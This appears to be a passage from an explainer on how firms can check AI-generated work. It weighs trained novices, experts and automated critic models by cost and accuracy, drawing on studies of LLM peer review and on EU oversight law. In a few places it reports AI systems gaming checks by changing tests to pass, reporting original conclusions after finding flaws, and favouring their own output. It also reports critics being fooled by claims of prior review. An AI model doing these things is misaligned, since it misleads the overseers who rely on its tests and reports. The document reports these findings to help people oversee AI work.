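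The experts need the same items, time and sources as the trainees. If only the experts can open the folder of briefing notes, the gap will partly reflect that access. Calculating the share separately for each kind of error also helps, provided the test has enough of each. The assistant might close nearly all of the gap on wrong totals and almost none of it on inferences about household demand, and an average of the two would hide where the firm still needs someone who knows the trade.

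## When is it better to send AI output to experts or automated critics?

A firm can check AI-generated work by training non-experts, paying experts to check everything, or using an automated critic, an AI system or program that searches for errors. It can also combine these, for example by having experts check only the items the critic flags. That combination can catch nearly as many errors as a full expert check at a fraction of the cost, but only if the critic finds most of the errors and doesn't flag too much correct work, and if someone can judge whether its flags are right.

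### A cost comparison

Suppose a firm has 1,000 claims from AI-written market summaries to check, and 50 of them are wrong. All the rates and prices in this example are invented:

- Trained novices catch 55% of the errors and cost $2 an item.
- Experts catch 80% and cost $20 an item.
- An automated critic flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the correct items, and costs $0.10 an item.

The critic flags 140 items, of which 45 are errors and 95 are correct. Experts charge $2,800 to check these items and catch 36 of the 45 errors (80%). The critic costs another $100, for a total of $2,900.

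| Arrangement | Errors caught | Cost | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices check everything | 27.5 | $2,000 | $73 |
| Experts check everything | 40 | $20,000 | $500 |
| Critic flags, novices check the flags | 24.8 | $380 | $15 |
| Critic flags, experts check the flags | 36 | $2,900 | $81 |
| Novices and critic both check everything, experts check whatever either flags | 38.2 | $8,375 | $219 |

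The last row assumes that novices wrongly flag 20% of correct items, as Trainee B did in the earlier worked example, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the critic's.

Experts who check everything catch four more errors than experts who check only the critic's flags. Catching those four errors costs an extra $17,100, or $4,275 each. That might be reasonable when checking drug doses, but it is hard to justify for an internal market summary.

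With these figures, it never makes sense to have novices check everything. Novices who check only the flags catch almost as many errors for about a fifth of the price. If the firm can afford to spend more, it can have experts check the flags, which catches 8.5 more errors than having novices check everything, for an extra $900.

This result depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. If it caught fewer than 69% of the errors, experts who checked only the items it flagged would find fewer errors than novices who checked everything. If it wrongly flagged 30% of correct items instead of 10%, the cost of using experts would rise from $2,900 to $6,700.

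The comparison also assumes that experts are equally good at checking flagged and unflagged items. They might do better on flagged ones, because about a third of those are wrong, compared with one in 20 overall, and people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common.

### When the critic and the experts miss the same errors

The critic misses five of the 50 errors, and the experts would miss ten. The figure of 36 depends on these misses being unrelated, but some errors are probably hard for both to catch.

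When experts check only what a critic flags, the critic's misses do no extra harm if the experts would have missed the same errors. Suppose the critic flags 45 of 50 errors, and experts checking everything would catch 40. If the experts would have missed the other five errors anyway, they still catch 40. If they would have caught all five, they now catch only 35.

Errors that both the experts and the critic miss do matter if the firm uses the critic to catch what experts overlook. In that arrangement, experts check everything and then recheck whatever the critic flags. The last column of the table assumes that they accept every correct flag.

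| Overlap between misses | Caught when experts check only the flags | Caught when experts check everything and use the critic too |
|---|---|---|
| The experts miss all five errors that the critic misses | 40 | 45 |
| Misses are unrelated | 36 | 49 |
| No overlap | 35 | 50 |

An automated critic is a worse choice if it shares blind spots with the AI system that wrote the work. Its catch rate on other material would then be misleading. If the critic caught only half of the errors in the market summaries, experts who checked its flags would find 20 errors, fewer than the novices.

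Using an AI critic from another company may reduce this risk. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, describes a system in which one AI model writes analysis software and a model from a different provider reviews it, partly because language models tend to favour their own output when they evaluate it.

### Fifteen models on the BMJ papers

The most direct comparison between automated critics and people uses the BMJ trial's papers with planted errors. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, tested 15 language models on them. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that the models found between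 53% and 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for the human reviewers.

The 99% comes from a different set of papers, though. According to GeekWeek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the BMJ papers and 99% in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, which contained the same 14 types of error. The researchers added these trials because the models might have memorised the older papers. Most of the new trials came out after the models' training ended, and the models had no internet access during the test.

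The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review, while the BMJ's reviewers had spent nearly two hours on a paper. None of the models had special training in reviewing medical research.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so some may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar objection, noting that a language model keeps looking for errors. The models could also apply current guidelines for clinical trials, some of which were not yet in common use when the reviewers did their work.

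Language models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, also did the grading. They compared each review with a fixed list of errors, without being told which model had written the review. The highest-scoring model was also Anthropic's, so the grading may have favoured it. The fixed list limits this risk, because the graders only had to decide whether a review had named a particular error. But if they accepted descriptions that were too vague, every model's score would be too high.

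The researchers also measured possible false alarms. On unaltered papers, the models reported flaws in 14–29% of cases, though GeekWeek Interia's coverage doesn't make clear whether a "case" is a whole paper or one possible error. Some of these reports may have been correct. The models also flagged papers in leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went further than the results allowed. There is no equivalent figure for the human reviewers, since the BMJ trial included no sound papers.

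If those rates applied to the firm's 1,000 claims, a critic that caught 96% of the errors would send between 181 and 324 items to the experts. The experts would catch about 38 errors at a total cost of $3,720 to $6,570, which is more than in the original example but far less than the cost of a full expert check.

Market summaries may be harder to check than clinical trials, which follow strict rules that a model can compare a paper against. But the models did flag unsupported conclusions, which is encouraging. A critic with broad business knowledge might well notice the flawed inference about household demand, and training helps least with that kind of error.

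### Reviews of whole papers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers submitted to a Harvard review service. The service paid its reviewers well and asked them to read the whole paper and be comprehensive, so they had less reason than the BMJ's reviewers to stop early.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, judged which review was better. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

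The judges compared the general quality of the reviews, so the study doesn't show how many of a paper's errors each reviewer found. It does give some evidence on false alarms. When King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the papers, incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave argues that the study doesn't support its headline conclusions, although he accepts that the AI reviews did better on almost every measure and cost far less. Ten pairs is a small sample for the human judgements. King and Worthington themselves cite a study of 119 articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a smaller study in which editors mostly preferred AI reviews.

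### The price of a strict critic

Zhou's experiment shows more clearly how a critic can catch nearly everything and still be burdensome to use. He planted 65 defects in astrophysics software, such as invented values, degrees confused with radians, and tests that could never fail. He also prepared 69 changes without planted defects.

Ordinary automatic checks first ran the software's tests, looked for missing files and searched for phrases that often accompany invented results. They stopped 18 of the 65 defects and none of the sound changes. A firm could run similar checks on market summaries without a language model, such as adding up regional sales in a spreadsheet.

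Eight AI models then reviewed the 47 defects that had passed and the 69 sound changes. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zhou chose for the system, had the highest number of each.

GPT-5.6 Sol caught 98% of the faulty changes but also rejected 58% of the sound ones. It could tell the two apart (d′ of about 1.8), but it was strongly biased toward rejecting changes (c of about −1.1). It named the planted defect in 44 of the 46 faulty changes it correctly rejected.

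The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. Most objections to the sound changes, where Zhou had planted no errors, identified real weaknesses in the tests or the code. But a reviewer who only wants to know whether a result is correct would still consider many of them a waste of time.

False alarms do little harm in Zhou's system, because another AI model revises the software and submits it again. But a strict critic can still hold up the work. In one run, the critic rejected all five versions of a new tool, and the system could reproduce only eight of the 14 target measurements.

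A critic this strict would send about 600 of the firm's 1,000 claims to experts, who would catch 39 errors at a total cost of about $12,100. A firm should therefore find out a critic's false-alarm rate as well as its catch rate before adopting it. If the critic can score each item, the firm may be able to raise the threshold for flags and accept a few more misses.

Repeating the check may also give a different answer. When Zhou submitted the same sound package ten times, the GPT models sometimes accepted it and sometimes rejected it.

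### Critics that miss errors or are easy to fool

Cheaper models can be much worse. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older, downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results gave 2.25.

The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked only for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and figures. At the higher rate, experts who checked only the flagged claims would find about nine of the firm's 50 errors, and trained novices would find three times as many.

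Under the ordinary instructions, neither model ever noticed when a paper reversed the direction of an effect. The models were worse at detecting errors when they were given the papers' figures, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. The models also scored rejected papers about 7 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.4.

The models in Rust's test did far better, probably because most were newer, though the papers and errors also differed. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had reasoning models look for serious errors in withdrawn papers, which contain natural errors instead of planted ones. OpenAI's o3 did best.

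Automated critics can also be manipulated. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes this problem in AI peer review. Zhou cites research in which AI reviewers were more likely to approve insecure code after someone claimed it had already passed a review, so he gives his critic no memory of earlier submissions. A firm could similarly remove comments such as "checked by the legal team" before the critic reads a document.

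An AI system may also learn to satisfy a check without doing the work properly. Zhou describes an experiment in which models received programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a solution that followed the instructions would fail. The strongest model still passed in 54% of the tasks, for example by changing the tests. A critic that only looks at test results would miss this.

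### Who judges the flags?

In the cost example, 95 of the critic's 140 flags are wrong. If nobody can tell which ones, the firm may replace correct claims with errors or learn to ignore the critic.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to search published astrophysics papers and announced 872 "major errors". Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. In the first, the model had flagged a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The model's proposed correction relied too heavily on a calibration method that researchers in the field generally avoid.

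Torrey could dismiss that flag quickly, but a non-expert would probably have found it convincing. His few examples show that checking a flag can take as much knowledge as finding the error, but they do not show how many of the 872 claims were wrong.

Experts can also be wrong when they disagree with an AI system. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test with 50 unpublished physics problems. The physicists who set the problems first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then consulted other experts and found mistakes in their own solutions. The model cost less than $3 a problem, while the physicists estimated that a leading expert would need almost a day.

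The opposite risk is that people accept AI output without questioning it. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases with AI advice. The physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the relevant decisions when the researchers had steered the advice towards such choices, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. A critic's ordinary false alarms may be less persuasive than advice designed to mislead, but an expert who agrees with a critic's flag may not have checked it.

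Another AI model cannot yet fully replace a human judge. In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, reported by Inc. Russia, GPT-6 Astra judged 135 AI-written research papers. Scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra had also written some of the papers, and it rated those highest. They may have been the best, but the same rating from a different judge would have been more credible.

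People and critics can do better together than either does alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model for finding faults in code written by ChatGPT. To train it, contractors inserted bugs into code and explained what was wrong. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the exact balance between people and critics has probably changed.

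### Why people still need training

A reviewer who works with an automated critic needs different training from one who works alone, because they have to judge whether a specific objection is right rather than search a whole document for errors. Practice material could consist of real objections from the critic, some correct and some mistaken, each followed by the right answer. None of the training experiments described so far tested this kind of practice.

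People can check many flags with little knowledge of the field. The office assistant can confirm that a total is wrong or a trade report is invented without an expert's help. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives an example from chemistry. Sebastian Pios noticed that an AI model's boiling points for some molecules differed from those in a well-known database, and assumed the model was wrong. When he checked the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database.

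The assistant may also have context that the critic lacks. A critic that receives only the market summary won't have the household subsidy deadline mentioned in the folder of notes. Even the whole folder wouldn't show that a client had asked about subsidies on the phone. The firm should give the critic every relevant document it can, but some relevant information may never have been written down.

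Someone also has to act on what the critic finds. Zhou cites a study of 800 AI agent runs in which the most common failure was finding a flaw during self-review and then reporting the original conclusion anyway. The firm usually remains responsible for any error it passes on, whatever the critic reported.

### Where to send each flag

A critic should give a reason for each flag, so that the firm can send it to the cheapest person who can judge it. Wrong totals and missing sources can go to trained non-experts, while doubtful inferences go to experts. If non-experts could settle half of the 140 flags as well as experts can, the total cost would fall from $2,900 to $1,640, and the firm would still catch 36 errors. Non-experts would need a simple way to send an expert any flag they couldn't settle, without having to justify the expense each time.

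The author is sometimes the best person to judge whether an automated critic has found a real error. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to a machine-learning conference, 35% said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts. These researchers knew their own work and could probably recognise a valid objection quickly. AI-generated work has no such author, but the person who requested it at least knows what it is for.

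Experts need enough time to check what an automated critic flags. Gulf News' *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* describes a program that searched 2.6 million cancer papers for wording typical of "paper mills", businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. It recognised about 91% of known paper-mill papers in testing, and flagged more than 250,000 papers for experts to examine. At half an hour each, checking them would take one person about 70 years of full-time work. Three journals are trying the program on new submissions, where there are fewer papers to check.

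Unflagged items also need some checking. In the cost example, five errors remain among 860 unflagged claims. An expert would charge $1,000 to check 50 of these at random and would find no errors about four times out of five, so finding none would be little evidence of how well the critic works.

The firm could measure the critic's catch rate more cheaply by planting errors. Testing the critic on 100 planted errors would cost $10, and the firm could estimate a catch rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. As in a test of people, the firm should also include correct items and some natural errors, and repeat the test whenever it changes the critic or the AI system that writes the summaries.

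Some claims should go to an expert even if the critic doesn't flag them. At these prices, an expert check of an unflagged claim costs $20 and has about a 0.5% chance of catching an error, so it is worthwhile if a missed error would cost the firm more than about $4,300. A few figures on which a large investment depends might meet that threshold.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or assess people's credit, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Suppliers must design the systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias.

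For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

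An internal market summary would not normally count as high-risk, so these rules would not apply to the office assistant. Where they do apply, the Act sets no minimum training hours or catch rate, so an organisation will have to decide for itself how to show that its overseers are competent. Catch rates and false-alarm rates from a test on the system's own output would be more convincing than a certificate of attendance.
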